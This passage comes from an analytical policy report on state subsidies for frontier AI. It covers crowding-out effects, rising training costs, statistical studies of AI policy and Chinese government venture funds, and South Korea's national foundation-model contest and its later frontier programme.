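A subsidy is wasted if it pays for something that would have happened anyway. Howell found signs of this in the Department of Energy and Air Force programmes, where awards seem to have crowded out private investment among larger companies that won many awards. Tax credits for angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies, had a similar problem. In American states that introduced them, the number of angel investments rose by about 18 per cent, but Howell and her co-authors found no increase in new high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the money went to deals that relatives and company insiders would have made anyway.

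Limited chip supply is a problem specific to computing programmes. Suppose the factories can make 10 million leading GPUs next year and have buyers for all of them. If a government pays for 100,000, its country's share of them rises by one percentage point, but other buyers get 100,000 fewer and the world's total computing power doesn't increase. The extra demand also pushes up the price, so part of the subsidy goes to the chip makers. If other governments respond with their own subsidies, the shares move back towards where they started, but the price stays higher. Over several years, high prices should lead manufacturers to expand, so the effect is strongest in the short run.

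Supply appears to be tight. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports shortages of GPUs and memory chips. TrendForce raised its 2027 spending forecast partly because scarce components had pushed up prices and some suppliers were demanding payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. More money would not have helped Microsoft in that case. Paying in advance could still help a government secure a place in the queue, and so move chips between countries.

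Suppliers further along the chain can also absorb a subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a government that refunds part of what companies pay to use an AI model. The developer can take back some of the benefit by changing its licence fee or making the AI model harder to adapt. Governments can also subsidise computing itself. Beijing's city government, for example, offers refunds of up to 30 per cent of computing expenses, from an annual budget of 100 million yuan. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), such subsidies always benefit consumers but are cost-effective only while computing and data preparation are fairly cheap; both are expensive at the frontier.

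A subsidy can also move an activity from one region to another without increasing the total amount. The region that attracts the activity still gains, but neighbouring regions can make the same offer, and the developer can then collect a subsidy for choosing among sites it already liked.

Finally, the state may back the wrong company. The risk is high in a market where only the best few products earn much, and the companies that apply for public money are not a random sample. Almost 40 per cent of the companies that won a first Department of Energy grant never applied for the larger one, and those that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules barred companies that were more than half owned by investors or that had changed their business strategy. Conditions on AI funding could also keep some companies from applying. A company with no plans to leave can easily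 promise to keep its headquarters at home, but one with better offers abroad may prefer not to apply.

### Why a one-off grant fades

Even a well-chosen grant loses its effect if the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run have cost about 2.4 times more each year since 2016, and 3.5 times more each year since 2020. If a grant covers a share s of this year's cost, and costs multiply by g each year, then the same sum t years later covers

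share = s ÷ gᵗ

If training costs grow at the slower rate, a grant that pays for half of a training run today would pay for about a fifth of next year's run and less than a tenth of the one after that. A government that spent $100 million in the first year would have to spend about $5.6 billion over five years to keep covering the same share.

Data centres fall behind in the same way. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if a government ordered a copy of today's largest site and took two years to open it, the copy would have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site by then. The EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each, while Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has some 550,000.

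Growth may slow as developers run short of power, capital and data. More efficient algorithms also help followers, because training a model as good as last year's best costs much less this year. This makes it easier to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier, but the leaders use the same algorithms and spend more.

A one-off grant can still have a lasting effect if it helps a company reach the point where customers and private investors pay for the next, larger round. This is the best argument for backing a company like Cohere, and it can be tested by tracking public money as a share of each round. The share should fall each time, and if it rises, the company is not catching up.

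### Is the frontier the right aim?

With costs rising like this, some analysts think most governments should not try to shift the frontier at all. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, argues that they should spend on capabilities that give them bargaining power. He draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states gain power by controlling points in global networks that others cannot easily do without, such as the international system for payment messages. Christoph considers a capability worth its budget if it strengthens the government's position in negotiations with suppliers, with other countries or in international organisations. A capability that many countries share may be useful, but it gives no such power.

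By this test, some expensive investments look poor. Anyone can download Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus model for free, so the Swiss government has nothing to withhold, and Christoph would count the model as research or standard-setting. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund paid $6 billion for JSR, which makes photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories need. Japan had already used its position in photoresists against South Korea in 2019, through export controls that cost no public money, and Christoph thinks that owning the company added little bargaining power. The controls also led South Korean companies to find other suppliers, so this kind of bargaining power weakens with use.

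He suggests cheaper sources of it: electricity and permitted land, data that others cannot easily collect, joint purchasing with neighbouring countries, and contracts that make it easy to change supplier. But a country that offers investors discounted electricity and a tax holiday gives away the value of its own scarce asset.

The strongest reply is that a country can lose access to foreign models. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning, and international access to the more widely used model did not return until 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with Europe's decision to build its own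 satellite navigation system, Galileo. Europe did so although the United States was an ally and GPS was free, because no American assurance could rule out a future shutdown.

The risk is a good reason to have an alternative, but the alternative need not be at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends domestic machines that can run open-weight models for government and critical services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs single-digit millions and may be more useful to most citizens than a few extra points on a benchmark. A government that can manage without a supplier can refuse its terms, so a fallback also adds some bargaining power, even though many countries could have the same one.

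Open-weight models are a limited fallback. Older capability is "a floor, not parity" in cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model. Most of the best open-weight models also come from China, which could stop their release, and in July 2026 the United States was reported to be considering restrictions on them. A government would therefore be wise to keep its own copies of the trained parameters and the machines to run them. A national frontier developer would offer better protection, but it would still need American chips, whose export the US government also controls.

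Some countries might try to reach the frontier together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project. Based on trends at the time, he expected a leading data centre in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power and the project to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any single company could fund. Allies would have a share in frontier development that few of them could afford alone. The United States would lead the project, however, so the allies' risk of losing access would depend on the terms of the agreement.

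Christoph concedes that governments cannot foresee every use of a capability, and that a strict test would have rejected some investments that later paid off. He would treat such spending as an option, a small payment now for the right to act later, with a limit on losses and a date for renewal or closure. For an AI programme, this could mean paying for a modest domestic team that knows how to train models, in case access to foreign ones becomes unreliable. The team could be worth its cost without advancing the frontier, but it would need enough computing time to keep its skills up to date, and the cost of that time also rises every year.

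## What do statistical studies of AI policy find?

Public money could either draw in private money or replace it, and only data can show which has happened. Few studies look at AI specifically. The broadest covers national AI policies in 42 countries, and most of the others concern Chinese government venture funds. These studies measure patents, software and investment, which provide only indirect evidence about frontier training runs.

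### Comparing countries over time

Liu and colleagues asked whether inventors become more productive after their government adopts an AI policy. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because AI patenting was rising almost everywhere. They therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that sets the change in places with a policy against the change over the same years in places without one:

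effect = (after − before, with a policy) − (after − before, without one)

Suppose inventors in two groups of countries average 1.40 AI patents a year, and one group then adopts an AI policy. The average rises to 1.50 in that group and to 1.65 in the other. Inventors in both groups file more than before, but the policy's estimated effect is a loss of 0.15 patents a year, or 9 per cent. This estimate assumes that the two averages would have moved in parallel if neither group had adopted a policy. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before the policy, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

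Countries also adopted their first policies in different years. The United States would be a poor control for Canada in 2016 because its own policy, which dates from 2011, could still have been affecting American inventors. To avoid such comparisons, the researchers built a separate dataset, or cohort, around each adoption, running from up to five years before it to up to eight years after. The controls in each cohort are countries that had no policy yet or never adopted one. They then stacked the cohorts and estimated a single average effect, β:

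output = β × policy + inventor effect + year effect + error

The inventor effect captures a person's fixed traits, such as ability, so the estimate comes from changes in the same person's output. The year effect captures yearly changes that all countries in a cohort share.

The patent data consist of about 1.57 million AI filings made worldwide between 2006 and 2019, identified by a classifier trained on filings that the US patent office had labelled as AI. The policy data consist of entries in an OECD database that GPT-4o classified as national AI policies in at least seven of ten runs.

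The 525,833 American inventors account for only 855,901 inventor-years, an average of about 1.6 each. Many of them never filed both before and after a policy, so the same-inventor comparison cannot measure a change for them and rests on less data than the full sample.

### More novelty, fewer patents

After a country's first AI policy, the share of an inventor's AI patents that were novel rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to inventors elsewhere, from an average of about 26 per cent. A patent counts as novel if no other patent from the same year has closely similar text. On the same relative basis, the number of novel patents rose by 3.4 per cent, but the total number of AI patents fell by about 9 per cent. Output weighted by later citations, a common measure of quality, fell by about 38 per cent. Inventors in countries with policies still filed more patents than before, but their output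 grew more slowly than elsewhere.

At average filing rates, 100 active inventors would produce about one more novel patent a year but 13 fewer patents in total.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as a J-curve, an initial dip followed by a larger gain. Inventors take on riskier projects, many of which fail, and the successes come later. Output starts to recover about three years after the policy. By the eighth year, countries with the policy have significantly more patents among the 1 per cent most cited than the control countries do, but still fewer patents in total.

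But among the countries with separate results, only the United States adopted a policy early enough for the data to cover eight years afterwards. By 2019, most other large patenting countries had policies too, so they could no longer serve as controls. Of the ten places with the most AI filings, only Taiwan is not listed as an adopter. The late recovery therefore comes largely from comparing American inventors with those in a few countries that patent much less, over years when the American AI industry was booming for many reasons.

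The effects also differed widely between countries. The novel share of Japanese inventors' patents rose by 6.5 percentage points, while their patent numbers fell by about 18 per cent. In China, patent numbers rose by about 13 per cent with no clear change in novelty. British inventors filed about 14 per cent fewer patents, with no measurable gain in novelty.

Financial support, such as grants and investment in companies, was associated with a 2.4-point rise in the novel share and 9 per cent fewer patents. Policies that built infrastructure, skills and networks were associated with a 3.6-point rise and 14 per cent fewer patents. Rules and ethical guidance were associated with declines in both the novel share and the number of patents. The first two categories are closer to today's investment programmes than the overall average is. However, governments often adopt several kinds of policy together,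 and each kind was estimated separately, so the effect attributed to a grant programme may partly be that of a computing centre.

### How firm are the results?

The fall in patent numbers passes a strict test of statistical significance, but the fall in citation-weighted output is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which carries a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues also assigned policy dates to countries at random, up to 1,000 times, and only about 3 per cent of these trials produced a comparable fall. Patent numbers still fell by 7 to 9 per cent when they left out the United States, China or both.

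These checks guard against chance and against the influence of a single large country. They offer less protection against some other national change that happened at about the same time as the policy. To check for such a change, the researchers ran a placebo test on patents unrelated to AI, on which an AI policy should have little or no effect. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

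| Change after the first AI policy, relative to controls | AI patents | AI patents, allowing for GDP per head | Non-AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | −9% | −6% | −9% |
| Citation-weighted output | −38% | −18% | −33% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% | −15% | −36% |

The estimated effects on non-AI patents are about as large as those on AI patents, although the paper describes them as much smaller. The non-AI estimates are less precise and none is statistically significant, but that does not mean the effects are zero. If something else had slowed patenting in these countries, we would expect an equally large fall in other fields. When we subtract the non-AI change from the AI change, the effect on patent numbers disappears. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker AI research could also have held back other fields, but it is hard to see why the spillover would be as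 large as the original effect.

Allowing for national income halves the decline in citations. Under another estimation method, which does not stack the cohorts, patent numbers do not fall and the novel share rises by only about one point. The shift towards novelty is better supported than the fall in output because it appears in every version, though its size varies. The placebo test did not cover novelty, so that shift too could reflect a wider change in these countries.

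The policies counted as each country's first are also a problem, because none of them resembles a subsidy for a frontier developer. Canada's is a directive on automated decision-making, which governs how federal bodies use algorithms. Germany's is a strategy for automated driving, and Norway's is a law on testing self-driving vehicles. Japan's is a supercomputing project, which is closer to a modern computing programme.

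The budget figures are even less reliable. The US average was about $6.5 billion a year in an earlier version of the study and is about $1.7 billion in the later one. The later version also puts the United Kingdom's budget at about $4.2 billion a year and the United Arab Emirates' at zero. In the study, larger budgets were associated with larger declines in patenting, but the budget figures are too unreliable to show much about whether spending more does harm.

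### The same decline, interpreted twice

In *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, the earlier version, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues called the decline counterintuitive. They attributed part of it to officials funding weak projects and turning down strong ones because they could not reliably identify the most promising. In the later version, whose main estimates are almost the same, they described the policies as "effective in incentivizing scientists" to take risks and the decline as a temporary drawback.

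The two versions differ most over American patents that acknowledge government funding. In the earlier version, these patents were more likely than others to be in the most-cited 10 per cent but no more likely to be in the top 1 per cent, and their advantage shrank after 2011. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of imperfect screening. The later version covers only 2011 to 2019 and finds that funded patents were about half as likely as others to reach the top 1 per cent. It takes this as evidence that the government was willing to back projects that would not attract private investors, who would probably have funded sure successes themselves.

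A public funder should expect failures, but this reasoning makes the policy hard to fault. It implies that the market would have paid for any funded project that does well, and that the state was taking risks whenever one does badly. The results also do not fit the risk-taking account very well. Risky projects should produce more breakthroughs and more complete failures, but the funded patents included fewer of both. They were less likely than others to receive no citations. American agencies seem to have chosen unusual ideas that produced middling results.

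Both versions also mention OpenAI's Stargate project. The earlier one describes it as a $500 billion partnership with government and private funding, and the later one lists it among US policy initiatives, but private investors finance Stargate. The mistake does not affect the estimates, because the data end in 2019, but it would matter in a similar study of recent years. Researchers who count a private project as policy because a president announced it are assuming that the government caused the investment, which is what they are trying to find out.

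### Government venture funds in China

The Chinese state has bought shares in AI companies on a large scale. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,863 government venture funds with a total of $912 billion, which it describes in one place as the funds' capital and in another as the amount invested. Most of the money comes from tax revenue, land sales and state-owned companies. About three-quarters of it goes through other funds, so the researchers traced shareholdings through up to four layers to link more than 90 per cent of the investment to actual companies.

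Chinese government venture capital funds put about 23 per cent of their investment, or $184 billion, into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Private venture funds invested a similar share in AI, 21 per cent, so the state did not favour AI much more than private investors did. The government money went to 9,623 AI firms, an average of about $19 million each, which could pay for substantial applied software but is far too little for a frontier training run. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, states that the money went to 1.4 million AI firms, but that figure counts all registered companies whose business descriptions contain keywords such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", including those that received no government money.

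The state also invested in different places from private funds, which cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds have a larger presence in poorer provinces than would be expected from the number of local AI firms, and home-town governments are especially important investors there. Government funds may therefore have spread AI companies more widely within China, which is a different aim from building one developer that can compete at the frontier.

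Beraja and colleagues measured the companies' performance by how many major AI software products they had made. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had made about three times as many of these products as government-backed firms. But the government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their output by about 500 per cent by the end of 2023. This is evidence against the view that officials wasted the money or gave it to friends.

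Part of the difference may come from the lower starting point. If a government-backed firm goes from 2 products to 12, a rise of 500 per cent, and a privately backed one goes from 6 to 30, a rise of 400 per cent, the second has the smaller percentage rise but has added more than twice as many products. In the actual data, the privately backed firms also finished with more software in total. The comparison also does not show how the government-backed firms would have done without the money. Officials may have been good at picking companies that were about to grow, which would not mean that the investment caused the growth.

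### Do private investors follow the state?

Of the 9,623 AI firms with government venture money, 4,115 also received private venture money. The government invested first in about 71 per cent of these. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund, and this difference was greatest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat the government's choice as information about the company. In China a company's prospects depend heavily on policy, and a government fund may know better than outsiders which firms fit that policy.

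The pattern suggests crowding in but does not prove it. The order of investment could reflect only the age at which each type of fund usually invests. If government funds tended to invest in a firm's third year and private funds in its fourth, the state would come first in most shared firms even if neither influenced the other. The 71 per cent also excludes the 5,508 AI firms, more than half of those with government money, that received no private venture money in the data.

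The difference between direct and indirect investment is better evidence because it shows that not all government money has the same result. But officials did not choose companies at random. They may have picked firms that were already talking to private investors, or firms whose owners had connections that both government and private investors valued. To separate the effect of the money from the effect of selection, researchers would need to compare firms that narrowly won government money with similar firms that narrowly missed it. Beraja and colleagues call their results descriptive, warn against applying them to countries without China's obstacles, and leave open whether the returns justify the cost.

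Other work on Chinese government funds has found both benefits and drawbacks. Cheng, Xu and Yang, in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found that a reform of these funds strongly crowded in private venture investment, though this result is not specific to AI. ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, an article on research covering 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, reports that government funds increased early-stage investment but seemed to discourage people from starting companies overall. Entrepreneurs outside the favoured sectors may have lost out. Both findings could be true if more venture money went to fewer new firms. In that case, measuring only venture investment would make the funds look successful while leaving out the decline in new companies.

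A 2026 preprint, *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation*, studies Chinese start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture capital between 2010 and 2019. It matches firms backed by government funds to similar firms with private backing and compares how their patenting changed. The government-backed firms filed significantly more AI patents. The effect was stronger where state-owned companies dominated the regional economy and weaker where corruption was higher. It also grew in the later 2010s, as China's AI policies developed.

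This does not necessarily conflict with the decline that Liu and colleagues found across countries, since their separate estimate for China also shows more patents. But every firm in the preprint had venture capital of some kind, so the comparison can show that government investors steer companies towards AI more than private investors do, but not that the companies would have done less without any outside money. A start-up with a government shareholder also has a reason to file AI patents, whether or not the patents are valuable, because filing them is an easy way to show that it is following national priorities.

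### Evidence from older research programmes

Studies of other technologies identify cause and effect better than studies of AI policy do. Howell's study of US energy research grants is the most convincing because it compared companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one, and the two groups were otherwise nearly alike. A first grant doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. This is strong evidence that small grants can attract private money to young companies, but weak evidence for giving hundreds of millions to an established one.

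Defence research may be the best comparison for larger sums. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research, using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Governments may raise research spending in industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The study therefore used predicted changes in defence research budgets to isolate shifts in public funding that did not depend on an industry's prospects.

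In money terms, the effect depends on how large the two budgets are to begin with:

extra private money per unit of public money = 0.5 to 0.6 × (private spending ÷ government spending)

If the government and companies each spend $100 million on research in an industry, an extra $10 million from the government leads companies to spend $5–6 million more. Total spending rises by $15–16 million, an additionality of about 1.5, so the government money clearly crowds in private spending.

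The same formula gives an implausible result for AI in the United States. Private AI investment there is nearly 50 times federal AI spending, so the formula implies that each extra public dollar would bring in about $24 or more of private money. Part of the problem is that the private figure includes much more than research. The estimate also comes from industries where public research budgets were a substantial part of the total, and there is no reason to expect it to hold where the public share is so small.

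Moretti and colleagues also found that government research funding in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. This may be good for the world, but it makes it harder for a country to raise its share of research. If foreign companies respond as strongly as domestic ones, total research rises but each country's share stays the same. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in AI. After a country adopted a national policy, the share of citations to its patents that came from abroad rose by almost 6 percentage points.

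*Shaping Innovation* (Baquié, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined industrial policies worldwide and found no average increase in domestic patent applications over four years. Applications did increase under policies that targeted infant industries or low-carbon technology. Frontier AI is young, but it is so well funded that it hardly fits the usual picture of an infant industry that needs protection. Foreign patent applications rose temporarily, perhaps because foreign inventors wanted legal protection in a market that the government was promoting. Patent filings in a country can therefore rise without any research moving there.

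### From patents to frontier models

Patents are a poor guide to where frontier AI is developed. China accounted for about half of the world's AI patent applications in 2019 and the United States for about a fifth, yet the strongest public models are American. Japan had the third-largest total for 2006 to 2019 and has no frontier developer. Many of the patents also cover technology quite different from frontier AI. In the American data, planning and control is the largest category, with about a third of patents, while natural language processing makes up 8 per cent and machine learning 3 per cent.

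Patenting habits also differ between countries. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that large private companies in established centres dominate American AI patenting, while universities and state-owned companies have a larger role in China. A policy that pays universities could therefore raise patent counts without helping the companies that train large models. Frontier developers can also keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them. Liu and colleagues tested for secrecy only among military AI patents and found no significant change there.

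Software counts have similar limits. A small face-recognition program and a large language model can each count as one product, even though the language model may cost thousands of times more to develop. Almost all the evidence also predates the current industry. Liu and colleagues' patent data end three years before the release of ChatGPT. Beraja and colleagues' investment records end in mid-2023, just before the founding of DeepSeek, one of China's leading open-weight developers.

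Comparing the same inventor before and after a policy also misses whether researchers move between countries, which matters most for location. If a programme attracted 1,000 researchers from abroad, their arrival would not count as an increase in anyone's productivity. After a policy, the number of AI inventors in a country fell by about 25 per cent relative to the controls. This is the closest thing to a test of location, but Liu and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the policies, because the numbers had already begun to fall before governments acted. A decline in AI talent may have been one reason governments adopted a policy.

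No study appears to use the location of frontier training runs as its outcome. Such a study would be difficult because frontier training probably takes place in fewer than ten countries, and developers often do not disclose which sites they use. If ten countries hosted large training runs and one started a subsidy, even finding that its share then grew more than any other's would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because chance alone would put that country first one time in ten.

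A record of individual training runs would help, showing each run's location, date, amount of computing, any public support, and the other sites the developer considered. Governments could also publish the scores of companies that applied for support and narrowly failed, which would allow comparisons like Howell's. The EU's gigafactory competition could provide such data, but with only four or five winners, the results would be closer to case studies than to a statistical test.

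## Have state-backed model projects reached the frontier?

None of the national model programmes in South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and India has produced a frontier model. South Korea provides the best evidence of why, because its government set a numerical target, publicly scored rival companies' models and concluded within about a year that the programme was too small. The other three countries have different aims, so being far from the frontier does not always mean their programmes have failed.

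### Five teams and a target of 95 per cent

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Korean models were to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) specifies that the comparison is with models released in the previous six months. The target therefore rises as leading foreign models improve, and a Korean team that improves more slowly falls further behind it.

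In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia and promised them support worth a combined 200 billion won (about $150 million), including data and GPUs, as The Korea Times reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver; the telecoms company SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, which grew out of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. The government lent GPUs to only three of them. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had won a separate tender to supply GPUs to the project, so the government was also their customer.

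The ministry planned to drop teams at each evaluation until two were left, and to support those two until the end of 2027. 윤 (2026) puts the whole project at 530 billion won in *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*. Much of that pays for computing. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* that the ministry values six months' rental at 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won for all three. That is nearly $7 per GPU hour.

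Each evaluation awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks), 35 for outside experts' judgement and 25 for user ratings. LG AI Research won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7.

Most of the 90.2 score had little to do with foreign models, so it is weak evidence of being close to the target. LG's 33.6 benchmark points included 9.2 out of 10 on tests by a Korean government agency and 14.4 out of 20 (72 per cent) on thirteen international tests. The other 10 came from tests of the team's own goals, on which LG and Upstage both got full marks. The Korea Times (2026) reported that LG's model, K-EXAONE, ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

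### The dispute over home-grown models

Two teams were eliminated in the first round, and Naver Cloud's exit caused an argument about what makes a model Korean. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry's definition requires a team to train the entire model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and learning process, although it may use open-source tools. The definition also requires that no outside licence restrict how the team uses the model.

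Naver built its model with open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into numbers a model can process. The encoders' licence allowed this, but the ministry disqualified Naver for keeping their existing weights, the values that earlier training had produced, instead of training new ones. Other teams had also faced accusations of plagiarism over open-source code and borrowed encoders.

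Whether this was reasonable depends on the programme's purpose. If the purpose is to protect Korea from being cut off by a foreign supplier, an encoder that Naver has already downloaded under a free licence is a small risk, and retraining it takes GPU time away from the rest of the model. If the purpose is for Korean engineers to learn how to build every part, borrowing an encoder leaves some of that learning undone. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, took the second view and wanted proof that a team had reset the weights and retrained them on its own data.

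The programme also lost Naver, one of its largest participants, because of the strict rule. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply. Only three teams had passed instead of the planned four, so the ministry reopened applications, and the start-up Motif Technologies joined in February.

### Why the highest-scoring model went out

By August 2026, each of the four teams had a new model. The table shows their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The highest score worldwide that month was 63, by a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

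| Model | Team | Index score | Share of the top score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

Motif had the least time to prepare and a small research staff. Its model, Motif 3, has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13.2 billion of them for each token, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). This mixture-of-experts design makes a large model much cheaper to train and run. The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry then eliminated Motif because of lower marks for usability.

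The scoring rules gave Motif's lead on the index little weight. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the Korean agency's tests counted for the other 15. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point index lead over LG gave it an advantage of only 4 points out of 100. The best and worst user ratings were 5 points apart, enough to cancel that advantage.

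Accounts differ on what decided the result. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) attributes it mainly to the user ratings. Ryu said that no single category was decisive and that the votes of 185 members of the public, worth 10 points, had not changed the outcome. The ministry published averages and gaps but no team's individual marks. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). In October the same three teams were still in the contest.

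Some people in the industry suspected one participant of tuning its model to the index. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

The ministry had good reasons to care about usability, because the programme was meant to spread AI through industry and public services. Upstage had connected its model to a Korean web portal and to Korean-designed chips, and SK Telecom already had many customers using its model. But the programme also had a performance target, and its rules removed the team closest to meeting it.

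Even Motif fell well short of the 95 per cent goal. Money Today calculated that a team would have needed more than 57 index points to meet it, though the threshold would be about 60 if measured against the top score of 63. The day before the ministry announced its results, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI models, noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. That Chinese open-weight model has 27 billion parameters in total, less than a tenth as many as Motif 3. A Korean ministry that only wanted a capable model to run on its own machines could have used this better one for free.

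Ryu nevertheless maintained that the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. Scores from different months are a poor way to check this, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing old tests with harder ones. The original K-EXAONE scored 32 in January, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* lists the same model at 22 on a later version of the index, on which Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, scores 60. Another of the company's pages, *K-EXAONE*, lists an estimated score of 14. The strongest evidence for Ryu's claim is Motif 3, which the ministry had just dropped.

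### How much computing separates them

The amount of computing in a training run gives a second measure of distance, one that does not depend on the choice of tests. SK Telecom's A.X K1, its model for the first round, is also a mixture of experts. About 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters are active for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. For such a model the usual rule counts active parameters only:

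6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 250 times as much. The strongest models of December 2026 may well have needed more, but their developers do not publish how much compute they used.

A thousand GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could train A.X K1 in about two months but would need 40 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. The B200 is faster. If a thousand B200s worked at twice that speed, and a team spent all six months of its state-funded GPU time on a single run, the run would total about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fortieth of Grok 4's. No team would do this, because it also needs the GPUs for experiments. Under these assumptions, the contest could not have provided enough GPU time for a frontier training run, whoever won.

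However, computing explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the frontier when it appeared in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice as much as A.X K1, which came out a year later. The rest of the difference must lie in data, training methods and experience, which are harder to buy than GPUs. Motif's result supports this, because Motif 3 has far fewer active parameters than A.X K1 but scored 12 points more than A.X K1's successor.

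### From a contest to a frontier programme

The ministry concluded that it had spread its money too thinly. Ryu told reporters in October that a thousand GPUs per company would not be enough to keep up with frontier models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Companies and experts the ministry consulted agreed that the country would have to concentrate its resources.

The change came suddenly in late September. In response to reports that the ministry might cancel the final round, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, promised on Facebook that the contest would continue alongside a new effort at the frontier. The government justified the new effort by pointing to advances in American and Chinese AI. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that those countries had already been advancing when the government designed the contest: "What was lacking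 was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). His objection is hard to answer, because the government based its 95 per cent target on the assumption that the leaders would keep releasing better models.

The frontier programme is much larger than the contest. In September the government proposed spending 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation and 800 billion won on about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The budget that the National Assembly passed on 2 December 2026 includes 4.6 trillion won, about $3.4 billion, for GPUs, data and skilled staff to start building a top-tier model (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). This is nearly nine times the reported cost of the whole contest. The ministry has not yet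 chosen who will receive the money.

The GPU budget is 385 million won (about $285,000) per GPU, far more than a chip and its share of a building normally cost, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and operation. The data budget would pay for about a tenth as many tokens as SK Telecom used for A.X K1, so the new data can improve a training set but not replace one.

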